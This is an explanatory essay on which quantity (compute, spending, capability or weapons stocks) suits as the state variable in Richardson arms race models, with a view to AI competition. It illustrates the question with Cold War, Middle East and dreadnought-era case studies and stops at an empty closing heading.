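# Choosing the state variable for AI arms race models: compute, spending or capability

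## Stocks, flows and Richardson's equations

An arms race is a lasting rivalry between hostile powers in which each acquires military capability because the other does. The best-known mathematical model of such a race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and Quaker who began to write the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. In his model, two rivals each build in response to what the other has, so the model needs a number for what each has. This number is called a state variable, a quantity that a dynamic model tracks over time and uses to compute what happens next. Modellers of military races have used warships, warheads and budgets as state variables.

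According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, although popular discussion often applies it to the competition between the United States and China. They reject it because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system, but they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI. Whatever the competition is called, Richardson's equations require two parties and a quantity to which both react, and it is far from obvious what that quantity is for AI.

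### The two equations

Richardson wrote x for the arms of country A and y for the arms of country B. The model gives the speed at which each changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

On the left, dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms grow, say per year. The term ky is A's reaction to B. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k is the strength of the reaction. The term −ax slows A down as its own arms grow, and Richardson took a to stand for the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences. The constant g is a grievance, which drives A to arm even when neither side has any weapons. It is negative when A is content. The second equation describes B in the same way, with l, b and h. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that disarmament alone does not last, because if both sides scrap everything while g and h stay positive, both begin to rearm at once.

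Whether the race ends depends on two products, ab and kl. Suppose A adds one unit of arms and keeps it. B builds until its own fatigue balances the new threat, which takes l/b units. A then wants k/a extra units for each of those, so the original unit comes back to A as kl/ab units. If that number is below one, every round of reaction is smaller than the one before, the additions sum to a finite amount, and A's arms settle at

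x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

with a matching formula for y. If the number is above one, every round is larger than the last and arms grow exponentially. So the race settles when ab is greater than kl and runs away when it is smaller. In the model both sides react continuously and not in rounds, but the exact solution has the same threshold. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, put the condition in words: the product of the two sides' economic self-restraint must exceed the product of their mutual fear.

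The grievances g and h do not appear in this condition, so they affect the level at which a race settles but not whether it settles. Two contented countries, with g and h both negative, can still race if kl exceeds ab and their arms start high enough. Richardson therefore suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intention is defensiveness.

Richardson's equations don't model decisions, and he admitted that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". This objection is less damaging than it looks, because equations with the same structure can also describe governments that do calculate. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* treats the build-up as a game in several stages between two such governments, and finds that their best strategies lead to this structure if their costs are quadratic.

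### What x and y stand for

Richardson kept changing the meaning of x. In a 1935 letter to *Nature*, it was a side's "preparedness for war". *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson, 1938) redefined x as threats minus co-operation, because the earlier definition left out trade, travel and correspondence. In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951), x and y were "war-like preparations", and he warned readers that the whole treatment was a caricature.

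Richardson tested the equations with defence budgets, less an allowance for trade between the two sides. France and Russia formed one side, Germany and Austria-Hungary the other. Their combined budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, in yearly steps of 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3 million. If the two alliances had the same coefficients and trade was constant, as Richardson assumed, the yearly increase should be a straight-line function of the total. The four points lie close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 per year, which is an estimate of k − a. Since that is positive, the race was a runaway one. The line reaches zero growth at about £195 million, which is below the 1909 total. Richardson concluded that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset that much defence spending.

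The fit is striking, but it is weak evidence because it relies on only four data points and two fitted numbers. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020), a review of the literature that followed, raises a deeper problem. The equations predict exponential growth in a runaway race, but the same growth would also appear if each country's military industry were expanding for domestic reasons, or if both countries were responding to a third.

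Smith, an economist, attributes both the model's success and its trouble to its lack of specificity. Because x and y could be almost anything, researchers could apply the equations in different fields. The two variables need not even be of the same type, as in Smith's example of the historical race between castle design and siege equipment. Lowe and Alcock (1969), in *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, replaced arms expenditure with total casualties and reported that the escalation in Vietnam fitted the equations.

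The same freedom makes the model hard to refute. A researcher who tests it has to choose a measure of arms, a time lag and a functional form, and if the test fails, the fault may lie in any of those choices and not in Richardson's idea. A researcher who wants the test to succeed can keep trying measures until one works. Smith judges the statistical evidence for stable equations of this type to be limited. Even a good estimate of the coefficient a doesn't settle how to interpret it, because the equation is the same whether the coefficient reflects fatigue, as Richardson thought, the speed at which a government moves towards a level of arms it has already chosen, or bureaucratic inertia.

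Military expenditure became a popular choice for x. Smith cautions that spending is an input to capability, not a measure of it. Two countries may need to spend very different sums to reach the same military strength, and comparing their spending also depends on the exchange rate the researcher picks.

### Stocks that wear out

Spending also differs from an arsenal because it is a flow, an amount per unit of time, whereas an arsenal is a stock, an amount that exists at a moment. Richardson's test of 1909–13 used a flow. Yet *The Richardson theory of ‘arms races’* (1975) reads his first formulation as a statement about stocks, in which a state's rate of acquiring arms depends on the arms that it and its opponent already hold. In *Some simple models of arms races* (1964), Intriligator likewise gave each side one policy variable, its weapons stock.

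If x in Richardson's equations is a stock of arms, dx/dt is the yearly change in the arsenal. If x is spending, dx/dt is the yearly change in the budget, so it is zero for a country that spends the same large sum every year, even though its arsenal may be growing quickly. Green's *Economics of the Arms Race* avoids this problem by defining an arms race as an upward adjustment in the quantity or quality of military stock and personnel, as distinct from military spending.

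A simple rule connects the two. In the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for the statisticians who estimate how much machinery and how many buildings a country has, a stock is the sum of past investment, corrected for retirement and loss of efficiency. The simplest version in symbols is

dK/dt = I − δK

where K is the stock, I is purchases per year and δ (delta) is depreciation, the share of the stock lost each year because items fail or are retired. With δ = 0.2 a fifth of the stock goes each year and the average item lasts five years. Obsolescence is different: it is the loss of an item's value because something better exists, although the item still works. A constant δ represents it badly, since a rival's new design can devalue a whole stock at once.

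Arms race theorists have used the same equation. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) write the change in a country's weapons stock as investment minus a term proportional to the stock. They describe this term as the resources consumed in maintaining the stock.

Now let x be a stock of arms, and suppose that planners decide their purchases in Richardson's manner, reacting to the rival, to their own holdings and to a grievance:

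I = ky − cx + g

Here c is the planners' own reluctance to buy more when they already have a lot. Putting this into the stock equation gives

dx/dt = ky − cx + g − δx = ky − (c + δ)x + g

This is Richardson's equation with a = c + δ. Wear therefore has the same effect as fatigue, which adds a fourth interpretation of a to the three Smith lists. An estimate of a from data on stocks alone cannot show how much is fatigue and how much is wear; separating them requires separate data on purchases. This applies only when x is a stock. A yearly budget does not wear out, so δ would not be part of a.

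An example with two identical rivals shows how much depreciation can matter. Let k = 0.5, c = 0.4 and g = 1 for both, with time in years, and let both start with no arms. Since the rivals are identical, y always equals x, and the race settles if a is greater than k. Without depreciation, a = 0.4 and dx/dt = 0.1x + 1, so arms grow without limit. With δ = 0.2, a = 0.6 and dx/dt = −0.1x + 1, so arms level off at x = 10, where each side buys 2 units a year and loses 2. The fears, grievances and purchasing rules are the same in both cases, so the different outcomes come entirely from how long the weapons last. The race settles if δ is above 0.1, which means an average life of less than ten years.

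All this assumes that planners let losses thin the stock. Suppose instead that they replace whatever they lose, on top of the purchases they would make anyway. Then I = ky − cx + g + δx, and the stock equation becomes

dx/dt = ky − cx + g

Depreciation has dropped out. The stock runs away exactly as it did when nothing wore out, and only spending shows the difference:

| Case | Stock, year 10 | Purchases per year, year 10 | Stock, year 20 | Purchases per year, year 20 |
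|---|---|---|---|---|
| No losses | 17.2 | 2.7 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Losses of 20% a year, no extra purchases to replace them | 6.3 | 1.6 | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Losses of 20% a year, full replacement | 17.2 | 6.2 | 63.9 | 20.2 |

The first and third cases look identical if we count only weapons, but the third looks more than twice as intense if we count only money. Real planners probably replace some but not all of their losses. If they replace a share r, a becomes c + (1 − r)δ, and in this example the race settles only if r is below one half. Full replacement is hard to sustain in a runaway race, because by year 20 it takes up nearly two thirds of all purchases. Richardson's fatigue term partly reflected expense, so spending that much on replacement would presumably raise c too.

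Game-theoretic models of arming tend to assume either that weapons accumulate and never depreciate or that nothing carries over from one period to the next. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) makes the first assumption. Two earlier models that Fearon discusses make the second, which he thinks suits the number of soldiers a state employs each year better than military capital.

### Candidates for AI, and four tests

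There are at least five candidates for the state variable in an AI arms race. Spending is the flow of money that companies and governments put into AI each year. Chips are a stock. Analysts count them in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's computing speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100 processor. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), so it describes a single project. Know-how is knowledge of how to build and train models, which both sides can use at once. Capability is what the models can do, usually measured by an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score.

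Four tests help in choosing compute, spending or capability as the state variable: whether the quantity persists, whether the rival can see it, whether the rival responds to it, and whether it tracks what could harm the rival.

Persistence matters because the equations compute next year's arms from this year's. Tanks physically last from one year to the next, but budgets persist only in a weaker sense. Smith notes that last period's arms figure is usually a very strong predictor of the current one, though for a budget that may reflect little more than habit. In Fearon's model, accumulation can let both sides stop building. Suppose an attacker needs twice the defender's weapons to win, and each side can build one unit per period. Both sides build for two periods and then stop, because one more unit would give only a three-to-two advantage. If weapons lapsed at the end of each period, neither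 side could reach that stopping point.

The term ky assumes that A sees B's true level of arms immediately, whereas real governments work from estimates that arrive late. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to every reaction in the model and find that even a race which satisfies ab > kl becomes unstable once the delay passes a certain length, with the two sides overshooting and correcting in swings that no longer die away. For the example above with δ = 0.2, their formula puts that length at about 1.4 years. This is only a rough guide, because they also delay the effect of a side's own arms, which makes sense for fatigue but not for wear. In Fearon's model, the worse each side is at noticing a sudden build-up by the other, the higher the level of arms at which both feel safe enough to stop.

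A rival may not respond to a quantity even if it is durable and public. In that case k is zero and there is no action and reaction, however steeply both curves rise. Smith cites the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who held that armament policy mostly follows domestic imperatives. The same doubt applies to AI. A company that buys chips because customers pay for computing time would keep buying if its foreign rivals closed, so its purchases belong in g, not in ky. A rival may also respond to the gap between the two sides rather than to the other side's level. Richardson tried replacing ky with k(y − x) and found that this version always settles. He rejected it as an adequate account because arms races do occur, though he had no doubt that such rivalry has some effect.

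A variable x passes the test of harm if B has reason to care about it. Missiles clearly pass. Spending passes less well, for Smith's reason that money is an input and because, as Green points out, spending figures miss qualitative changes in weapons. General-purpose technology adds to the problem, since the same chips can be used to run an advertising system or plan a cyberattack, and a count of chips doesn't distinguish between these uses. A measure of capability is closer to what a rival might fear, but test scores still don't directly measure military usefulness. Variables that better reflect harm are also often harder for a rival to observe. Governments publish at least part of their defence budgets but try to keep the accuracy of their missiles secret.

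## Military budgets versus weapons inventories in two arms races

Whether two countries appear to be racing can depend on whether a researcher looks at their budgets or their weapons. Two studies from the Cold War, one of the superpowers and one of the Middle East, show this. Both build on Richardson's equations, and both favored weapons over budgets as the measure.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

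*Differential Paths to Parity* (Ward 1984) models both arms spending and arms accumulation by the United States and the Soviet Union from 1952 through 1978. In the model, a government can react to its rival's budget, but Ward argues that the superpowers responded mainly to the balance of strategic and conventional forces, which many years of spending had built up.

Soviet military spending kept rising whatever the United States did, so budgets alone suggested that there was no arms race. The relative size of the two countries' weapons stocks suggested instead that the Soviet Union was racing to catch up.

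*The Significance of Divergent U.S.-USSR Military Expenditure* (Alexander, Becker and Hoehn, 1979), a RAND note for the US Air Force, gives the CIA's estimates of American and Soviet military spending. American spending rose steeply until 1968 and then declined through 1976, while Soviet spending seems to have grown continuously from 1965. If the Soviet government had been copying American budgets, it would have cut its own after 1968. It had much less reason to do so if it was comparing arsenals, because a country that spends less still has the weapons it bought earlier.

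A country's reaction to its rival's weapons stock can be invisible in the two countries' budgets. Suppose country A holds 100 weapons and country B holds 40, and a tenth of each stock wears out every year. B replaces its losses and also buys 5 per cent of the gap between the two arsenals. A has been buying 10 weapons a year, just enough to stay at 100, and now cuts this to 8. Over the next ten years, A's arsenal shrinks to 87 and B's grows from 40 to 61. B's purchases still rise slowly, from 7.0 to 7.4 a year, because B has more to replace. Everything B buys beyond replacement is a response to A's stock, and without A's cut B's purchases would have reached 8.2, but anyone who compared only the budgets would conclude that B ignores A.

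The result for stocks has a weakness too. Steadily rising Soviet spending would have narrowed the gap in arsenals even if Soviet planners had never looked at American forces, especially while American spending was falling. The two explanations predict different behavior only once the sides are level, when a country that was trying to catch up should slow down, unlike one arming for its own reasons. Ward's data end in 1978, too early to settle this, and Ward adds that the dynamics of the competition seemed to be changing markedly.

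Ward revisited the study after the Cold War and noted that tension rose in the first half of the 1980s, but that the Soviet Union began withdrawing sizable forces from Eastern Europe in late 1988. By one estimate, Soviet military power shrank by about 20 per cent by the end of the decade. It is hard to see how coefficients estimated on data from 1952–78 could have predicted that.

### What the money bought

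Equal spending may not buy equal military capability. Alexander and colleagues explain that a weapon's price reflects its production cost rather than its value in war, and that the United States and the Soviet Union designed weapons very differently. Soviet designers kept equipment simple and reused components, so several of the systems RAND examined cost a half or a third as much to produce as similar American ones. But simpler weapons could perform fewer missions, which might force the Soviet Union to field more of them, and backward technology made some Soviet equipment more expensive than its American counterpart. Alexander and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from design styles alone which side spent more efficiently.

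Even the size of the spending gap depended on the currency. In the late 1970s, Soviet spending exceeded American spending by about 45 per cent in dollars, but by about 25 per cent in roubles. The dollar figure estimates what it would cost the United States to field the Soviet force, so it values a very large number of Soviet conscripts at American rates of pay. The rouble figure values American technology at Soviet prices, which were high for advanced equipment. Neither method is wrong, but each country's currency makes the other country's spending look larger. When the United States sharply raised military pay in the late 1960s, the dollar value of Soviet spending also jumped, although the raise added nothing to the Soviet forces.

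The yearly estimates suggest a wide Soviet lead, but the two countries' cumulative outlays from the mid-1960s to 1978, measured in dollars, were roughly equal. Alexander and colleagues regarded a sum over a decade or more as a much better approximation to the value of a force than any single year's outlay. The sum still needs to be corrected for wear and losses. They thought that leaving out this correction might understate the Soviet position, given what the United States had lost in Vietnam.

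The Soviet defence budget was hard to observe because the government published only a single figure, which Western analysts agreed was unreliable. For everything except research and development, the CIA therefore counted Soviet forces and activities and multiplied the counts by prices. Most of its spending series was a list of physical things expressed in money, which blurs the distinction between budgets and inventories as state variables.

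### Israel and its neighbours

Budgets were even less useful in the Middle East. Rattinger (1976), in *From War to War to War*, studied the build-ups of Israel, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan and Syria between the wars of 1956, 1967 and 1973. He called military spending a "rather meaningless indicator of capability" for most of these countries, because they obtained weapons through aid and gifts as well as purchases, and sometimes gave political allegiance in return. Donated weapons added to a country's arsenal but did not appear in its budget. Information about hardware was comparatively good, and Rattinger thought that this and the level of hostility made budgets less important in how these governments saw each other.

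He therefore counted tanks, combat aircraft and warships for every year from 1957 to 1973. For 1966 onwards he took the numbers from *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of the world's armed forces. For earlier years he estimated them from records of arms deliveries, subtracting depreciation with a formula that Leiss and Kemp had published in 1970. This method calculates a stock as past additions minus what has worn out, so some of the decay that a regression finds in the early series may come from the depreciation formula.

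No such formula accounts for wartime losses. Between the 1966 and 1967 entries, Egypt's tanks drop from 970 to 370 and its combat aircraft from 430 to 225. A year later, the aircraft count is back to 400. A budget series would not show the losses, and any replacements that Egypt paid for would appear as a sudden escalation. Rattinger analysed the years before and after the 1967 war separately because he thought it unrealistic to expect the same pattern of reaction in both periods.

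Counting weapons gives an old fighter the same weight as a new one, so Rattinger also built a capability score. Military experts who judged weapons most often looked at speed, payload and combat radius, the distance from base at which a weapon can fight and still return. Rattinger multiplied these three for each type of weapon and added up the results for each country. Payload was hard to define for ships, so he replaced it with a rank from 1 to 8 for the main armament. His aircraft scores correlated at 0.89 with another researcher's index, built with a different statistical method.

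For aircraft the choice between counting and scoring reverses the picture:

| | Israel, 1967 | Israel, 1973 | Four Arab air forces, 1967 | Four Arab air forces, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 220 | 482 | 400 | 1,178 |
| Total capability score | 380,000 | 3,520,000 | 785,000 | 2,710,000 |
| Average score per aircraft | 1,730 | 7,300 | 1,960 | 2,300 |

Israel's fleet grew 2.2 times in number and 9.3 times in score. Relative to the combined Arab total, it fell from 55 to 41 per cent by number but rose from 48 to 130 per cent by score. Much of the change came between 1969 and 1970, when Israel gained 55 aircraft, a fifth of its fleet, and its score tripled. Only the arrival of far more capable types can explain that jump in score.

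For tanks, the choice between count and score hardly matters over the same years. The number of Israeli tanks grew by a factor of 1.7, and their total score by a factor of about 1.8. A simple count is a reasonable state variable as long as the quality of the items changes slowly, but it fails when a new generation arrives.

The ninefold increase should be treated with some caution, though, because the score is a product. An aircraft with twice the speed, payload and radius of another scores eight times as much, but nobody has shown that it is worth eight of the other in combat. Taking the cube root of each aircraft's score would keep the ranking of aircraft types the same but make the better aircraft worth only two of the other, so national totals would grow far less. The direction of the change in Israel's favour is therefore more trustworthy than its size, and capability scores for AI have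 the same limitation. The aircraft score also leaves out pilots, radar and air defences on the ground.

### Which reactions survived

Rattinger fitted a yearly version of Richardson's equation to these data:

Xₜ = (1 − a)Xₜ₋₁ + kYₜ₋ᵢ + error

Here Xₜ is one side's arms in year t, Yₜ₋ᵢ is the other side's arms i years earlier, and a and k are fatigue and reaction as before. He also tried a version in which a country tolerates some rate of growth in its rival's arms and reacts only to the excess. In one case he estimated the tolerated rate at about −22 per cent a year, which means Israel would have had to shrink its air force that quickly to stop Syria from responding with more aircraft.

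Many reactions that looked convincing at first disappeared after he corrected for autocorrelation. A regression's residual is the difference between each year's actual figure and the equation's prediction, and residuals are autocorrelated when they resemble those of earlier years. If the Soviet Union decides, for its own reasons, to send Syria large shipments for three years, the equation will predict too few Syrian weapons in all three. Ordinary regression treats these errors as three separate pieces of evidence, although they have one cause, so a chance pattern can look significant.

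There is a further problem when the equation contains last year's arms, as Richardson's does. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, a companion article on method, explains it for the simplest case, in which no rival appears at all. Let α be the true share of last year's arms that carries over into this year, and ρ the share of last year's miss that carries over. Ordinary regression does not find α, even with unlimited data. It settles on

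(α + ρ) / (1 + αρ)

If α and ρ are both 0.5, the regression estimate of α is 0.8. Since a = 1 − α, a fatigue of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.2, making a strongly restrained country seem barely restrained. The bias is usually much smaller when the equation also includes outside influences.

The remedy is generalised least squares. The researcher estimates ρ from the residuals, subtracts that share of last year's value from every variable, and reruns the regression on what remains, which is closer to each year's new information. Rattinger did this whenever the measured autocorrelation exceeded 0.15, as it did in more than three quarters of his regressions. He set the threshold low because ordinary regression also understates ρ. In the example above, a true value of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.2.

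These are the reactions that remained:

| Forces | 1956–1967 | 1967–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Armies | Jordan reacts to Israel's tanks | Israel reacts to the combined Arab tank forces, to Iraq's tanks and to the size of Iraq's army |
| Air forces | Syria reacts to Israel; Israel reacts to Egypt and to the combined Arab air forces | Israel reacts to the number of personnel in the Egyptian and combined Arab air forces |
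| Navies | Egypt and Syria react to Israel; Israel reacts to Syria and to the combined Arab navies | Israel reacts to Egypt and Syria; Syria reacts to Israel's missile boats and other major ships |

Before 1967 both sides reacted, so Rattinger considered "arms race" a fair description. After 1967 Israel did nearly all the reacting. He suggested this was because Egypt and Syria, and probably Iraq, had decided early on to go to war again and took whatever weapons they could get. If so, a lack of reaction can be a worse sign than a race. In earlier work with budgets, Rattinger had found fairly strong interaction before 1967 but nothing significant afterwards, so the budget data had not shown Israel's response to Arab tanks.

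Israel's aircraft score rose more than any other series described here, yet after 1967 no reaction in aircraft numbers or scores remained on either side. A variable can record a large change in the military balance and still be a poor state variable for an action–reaction model if the change depends on what a supplier is willing to deliver rather than on what the rival has.

### Why the estimates stay fragile

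Rattinger estimated 432 equations for the first period and 648 for the second, and accepted a reaction if it was significant at the 5 per cent level. If no country had reacted to any other, and the tests were independent, up to about 54 of the 1,080 could have passed by chance. He answered this objection by noting that at most three equations, differing only in time lag, used the same subset of the data. That limits the search within each pair of series, but he still tested many pairs.

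Short series make the danger worse. Rattinger warns in the article on method that with six observations and four explanatory variables, even an equation that accounts for 98 per cent of the variation is not significant. One of his own surviving results links the size of Israel's army to the size of Iraq's three years earlier with a nearly perfect fit, but it uses four observations to estimate three numbers. In his manpower table, Israel's army stays at 61,500 from 1968 to 1972 and jumps to 94,500 in 1973, while Iraq's stays at 70,000 until 1969 and jumps to 85,000 in 1970. The estimated reaction seems to amount to matching Iraq's jump with Israel's three years later. Rattinger acknowledged that some of the patterns might be spurious, and he described reaction as only one of many influences on arms levels, and not a very stable one.

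Smith's objection to Richardson's own test, that different causes can produce the same growth, would still apply with longer series. Suppose two countries each hold 100 weapons and expand by exactly 5 per cent a year. One explanation is that neither pays any attention to the other, and each has an arms industry that grows by itself. In Richardson's terms, k = 0 and a = −0.05. Another is that each fears the other intensely and is also heavily burdened by its own arms, with k = 0.25 and a = 0.20. The second explanation also gives each country 25 − 20 = 5 new weapons in the first year, and the same growth as the first in every later year. No statistical method can choose between them from these data. But if one country disarmed, the other's arsenal would keep growing under the first explanation and start to shrink by 20 per cent a year under the second.

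To test whether two rivals are racing, a researcher needs years in which their buildups diverge for some outside reason, because smooth parallel growth provides almost no evidence either way. The fall in American spending after 1968 caused such a divergence, so the evidence against a superpower race in budgets is fairly informative.

India and Pakistan long seemed the best example of a stable relation between two countries' military spending. According to Smith, their spending in constant dollars between 1962 and 1997 gave more support to Richardson's process than most cases do, but the relation seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons are a plausible cause, since a budget counts a rupee spent on warheads the same as a rupee spent on tanks, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Dunne and Smith (2007) conclude more generally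 in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* that theory gives little reason to expect the coefficients of an arms race to stay constant, and that most of the evidence confirms they do not.

Researchers disagree about whether South Asia has had an arms race. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that studies of Indian and Pakistani spending were not unanimous. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) notes that earlier studies of rival countries found little support for a clear-cut arms race, despite trying many specifications and data sets. For India and China, *China, India and the contest for the Indo-Pacific* (2019) reports no statistical evidence that either country's military spending affects the other's. For Greece and Turkey, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found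 that the two countries' spending moves together over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations require.

The right variable may be hostility rather than a quantity of arms. In a 1994 study of India and Pakistan, the political scientist Ido Oren argued that each government responded more to the other's hostility than to the other's military spending. If he is right, a regression of one budget on the other can still find a "reaction", because a border crisis raises both budgets in the same year. The obvious answer is to add hostility to the model. Richardson's equations could even track it directly, since, as Smith notes, x and y can stand for hostility or friendliness instead of arms.

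Every added candidate also gives a researcher another chance to find a measure that fits by coincidence. A result is much more persuasive if the researcher chose the variable beforehand, for a reason such as Rattinger's about aid and gifts, and if the equation still fits in later years, a check Rattinger proposed for his own equations.

### When to use budgets and when to use inventories

Arms race researchers mostly use military spending, and less often stockpiles of particular weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. Spending data can cover longer periods. The series for India and Pakistan runs to 36 years, whereas Rattinger had seven years of inventories for his second period. Money is also the only common unit for adding up unlike things, such as a submarine and an infantry division. Alexander and colleagues therefore defend spending as a second-best measure of total effort, though they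 reject it as a measure of power.

Budgets can also respond quickly. A frightened government can raise spending in its next budget, but the ship it orders may take years to arrive. A researcher who looks only at inventories has to guess this delay, and may miss a real reaction if the guess is wrong. The drawback is that habit and domestic bargaining also affect budgets. Rattinger suspected that Richardson's model is least valid for races in spending, and that bureaucratic routine is least useful for explaining the growth of capability.

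Inventories are a better measure than budgets when weapons arrive as gifts, when wars destroy them, or when the question is what one side could do to the other immediately. They also let a researcher study one kind of weapon at a time. Rattinger found the contest in missile boats between Israel and Syria only after separating those boats and the other major ships from the rest of the two navies. A total for either country's defence would have hidden it.

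He also suggested including both numbers and capability in one model, to test the common claim that Israel used quality to offset Arab superiority in quantity. His aircraft figures fit that claim, but seeing this requires both measures. Dunne and Smith note that most research deals with races in which both sides accumulate the same kind of thing, because these are easiest to estimate. They suspect that races in quality between unlike opponents may matter much more.

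## The dreadnought race and a fleet made obsolete

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that navies soon classed battleships as dreadnoughts or pre-dreadnoughts. Britain had far more of the older ships than Germany did, so the new design devalued Britain's lead.

According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, a typical battleship around 1900 had four 12-inch guns, a mixture of smaller ones and a top speed of 15 to 18 knots. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, could fire eight of them to one side, and reached almost 21 knots with its new turbine engines. This change would hardly have shown in a budget. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, cites a contemporary estimate of £1.5 million for a ship of the Lord Nelson class, the last British pre-dreadnoughts, and an official cost of £1.68 million for Dreadnought. By these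 figures, Dreadnought cost 12 per cent more and could fire twice as many heavy guns in a broadside, although a former chief designer of the navy thought the official cost far too low.

### Two ways of counting

| Date | All battleships, Britain | All battleships, Germany | Dreadnoughts only, Britain | Dreadnoughts only, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 1908 | 59 | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 April 1912 (forecast from 1909) | 42 | 31 | 16 | 13 |
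| Outbreak of war, 1914 | – | – | 29 | 17 |

The 1908 figures come from The Colonist's *British and German Ship-Building* (1909), a newspaper summary of an official return. The forecast comes from a statement to Parliament by the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy (Hansard, 1909). The 1914 figures are from 1914-1918-online. From 1912 on, the dreadnought figures include battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed.

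Britain's lead over Germany shrinks from 25 ships to 11 if we count every battleship, but grows from one ship to three and then to twelve if we count only dreadnoughts. The first comparison is not quite like for like, because the 1912 total leaves out pre-dreadnoughts aged 16 years or more. Still, Germany appears to be slowly catching up with a dominant navy on the first count, while on the second the two countries start almost level and Britain pulls ahead.

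The total for 1908 also overstated Germany's strength. Sixteen of its 34 battleships displaced less than 10,000 tons, and eight of those displaced only about 4,000. Among ships of at least 10,000 tons, Britain led by 57 to 18.

Britain's lead came from ships it had bought years before. In the six years to March 1906 it completed 348,385 tons of battleships to Germany's 143,122, according to Hansard's *Naval Construction*. But the First Lord told Parliament in 1909 that Britain had provided for 12 battleships and 4 armoured cruisers in the five programmes from 1905–6 to 1909–10, while Germany had provided for 12 and 5. Once the older ships became obsolete, the useful fleet was little more than the ships ordered in the last few years, and Britain had no lead in those.

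Even the number of dreadnoughts was disputed. An MP warned that Britain would have 34 to Germany's 23 in April 1915, a margin of 48 per cent when the Admiralty wanted 60. Winston Churchill, by then First Lord, replied that the correct British figure was 37 (Hansard, *Great Britain and Germany*). He included the battlecruiser New Zealand and the two Lord Nelsons, and so raised the margin to 61 per cent without ordering any new ships. The figure of 17 German ships in 1914 may be too low. It matches the 13 dreadnoughts and 4 battlecruisers that Churchill listed for Germany's High Sea Fleet that April, but he also mentioned three more German ships that were abroad (Hansard, 1914).

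### How one design devalues two fleets

Planners can predict steady wear. The German fleet laws called for 38 battleships under 20 years old in 1920, according to Hansard (1910). Maintaining a fleet like this takes an average of 38/20 = 1.9 new ships a year, whatever other countries do.

Ships did not become obsolete on any such timetable. Germany was still finishing pre-dreadnoughts in 1908, and they were already out of date when they entered service. The parliamentary return of the world's fleets had no age limit in 1908, and the limit used in the 1910 return would not have removed these ships. It left out battleships launched more than 20 years earlier, so a pre-dreadnought launched in 1905 would have stayed on the list until 1925.

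Suppose an older battleship is worth a fraction w of a dreadnought. Britain's fleet in March 1908 was then worth 1 + 58w dreadnoughts and Germany's 34w, so Germany needed 1 + 24w new ships to draw level:

| Value of an older ship (w) | Britain | Germany | New ships Germany needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 34 | 25 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 1/3 | 20.3 | 11.3 | 9 |
| 1/10 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
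| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The naval annual *Jane's Fighting Ships* estimated that *Dreadnought* was worth two or three ordinary battleships, which puts w between a third and a half. On that estimate, the new design cut Germany's task of catching up by about half to two thirds, although both fleets lost value at the same rate. The estimate treats all older battleships as equal, so it overrates the small German ones.

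In the stock equation, steady wear removes δx, which depends only on a country's own holdings. Obsolescence adds a loss that depends on how fast either side improves its designs. Wear damps a race, as in the earlier example of two identical rivals, but obsolescence can speed it up because each new ship changes the balance more. If all ships counted equally, five extra German battleships in 1908 would have cut Britain's margin from 74 to 51 per cent. If each older ship counted as a third of a dreadnought (w = 1/3), five extra German dreadnoughts would have cut it from 79 to 24 per cent. In Richardson's terms, obsolescence raises a, as wear does, but it also raises k, the strength of the reaction to the rival's building, so whether the race settles depends on whether a or k rises more.

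Replacement can also set off more replacement. Suppose each improved ship on one side leads the other to replace r older ships early with ships that are better still. One extra ship then leads to r replacements on the other side, r² on the first side, and so on. If r is below one, the total, including the first ship, is 1/(1 − r), or two ships for r = 0.5 and five for r = 0.8. If r is one or more, the building never stops. Under steady wear, r is zero and an extra ship leads to no further replacements.

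Both governments could have written down their old fleets and ordered no new ships, and the balance would have stayed roughly where it was. But each could now overtake the other cheaply, so neither could safely rely on the other to wait.

The building figures fit this account only in part. According to Hansard's *Battleships British and German*, Britain completed 27 battleships from 1899 to 1905, or 3.9 a year, and Germany completed 14, or 2 a year. From 1906 to July 1912, the rates were about 3.5 and 2.6, including battlecruisers. So German building sped up at first and British building did not, even though the earlier figures leave out armoured cruisers. British building sped up later, as the forecasts for 1912 and 1915 imply 18 more British dreadnoughts in three years, or six a year, against just over three a year for Germany. Obsolescence is one explanation, but a German law from before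 Dreadnought already provided for a large fleet, and Britain might have responded to that by building more ships, whatever their design.

### Did Britain gain by moving first?

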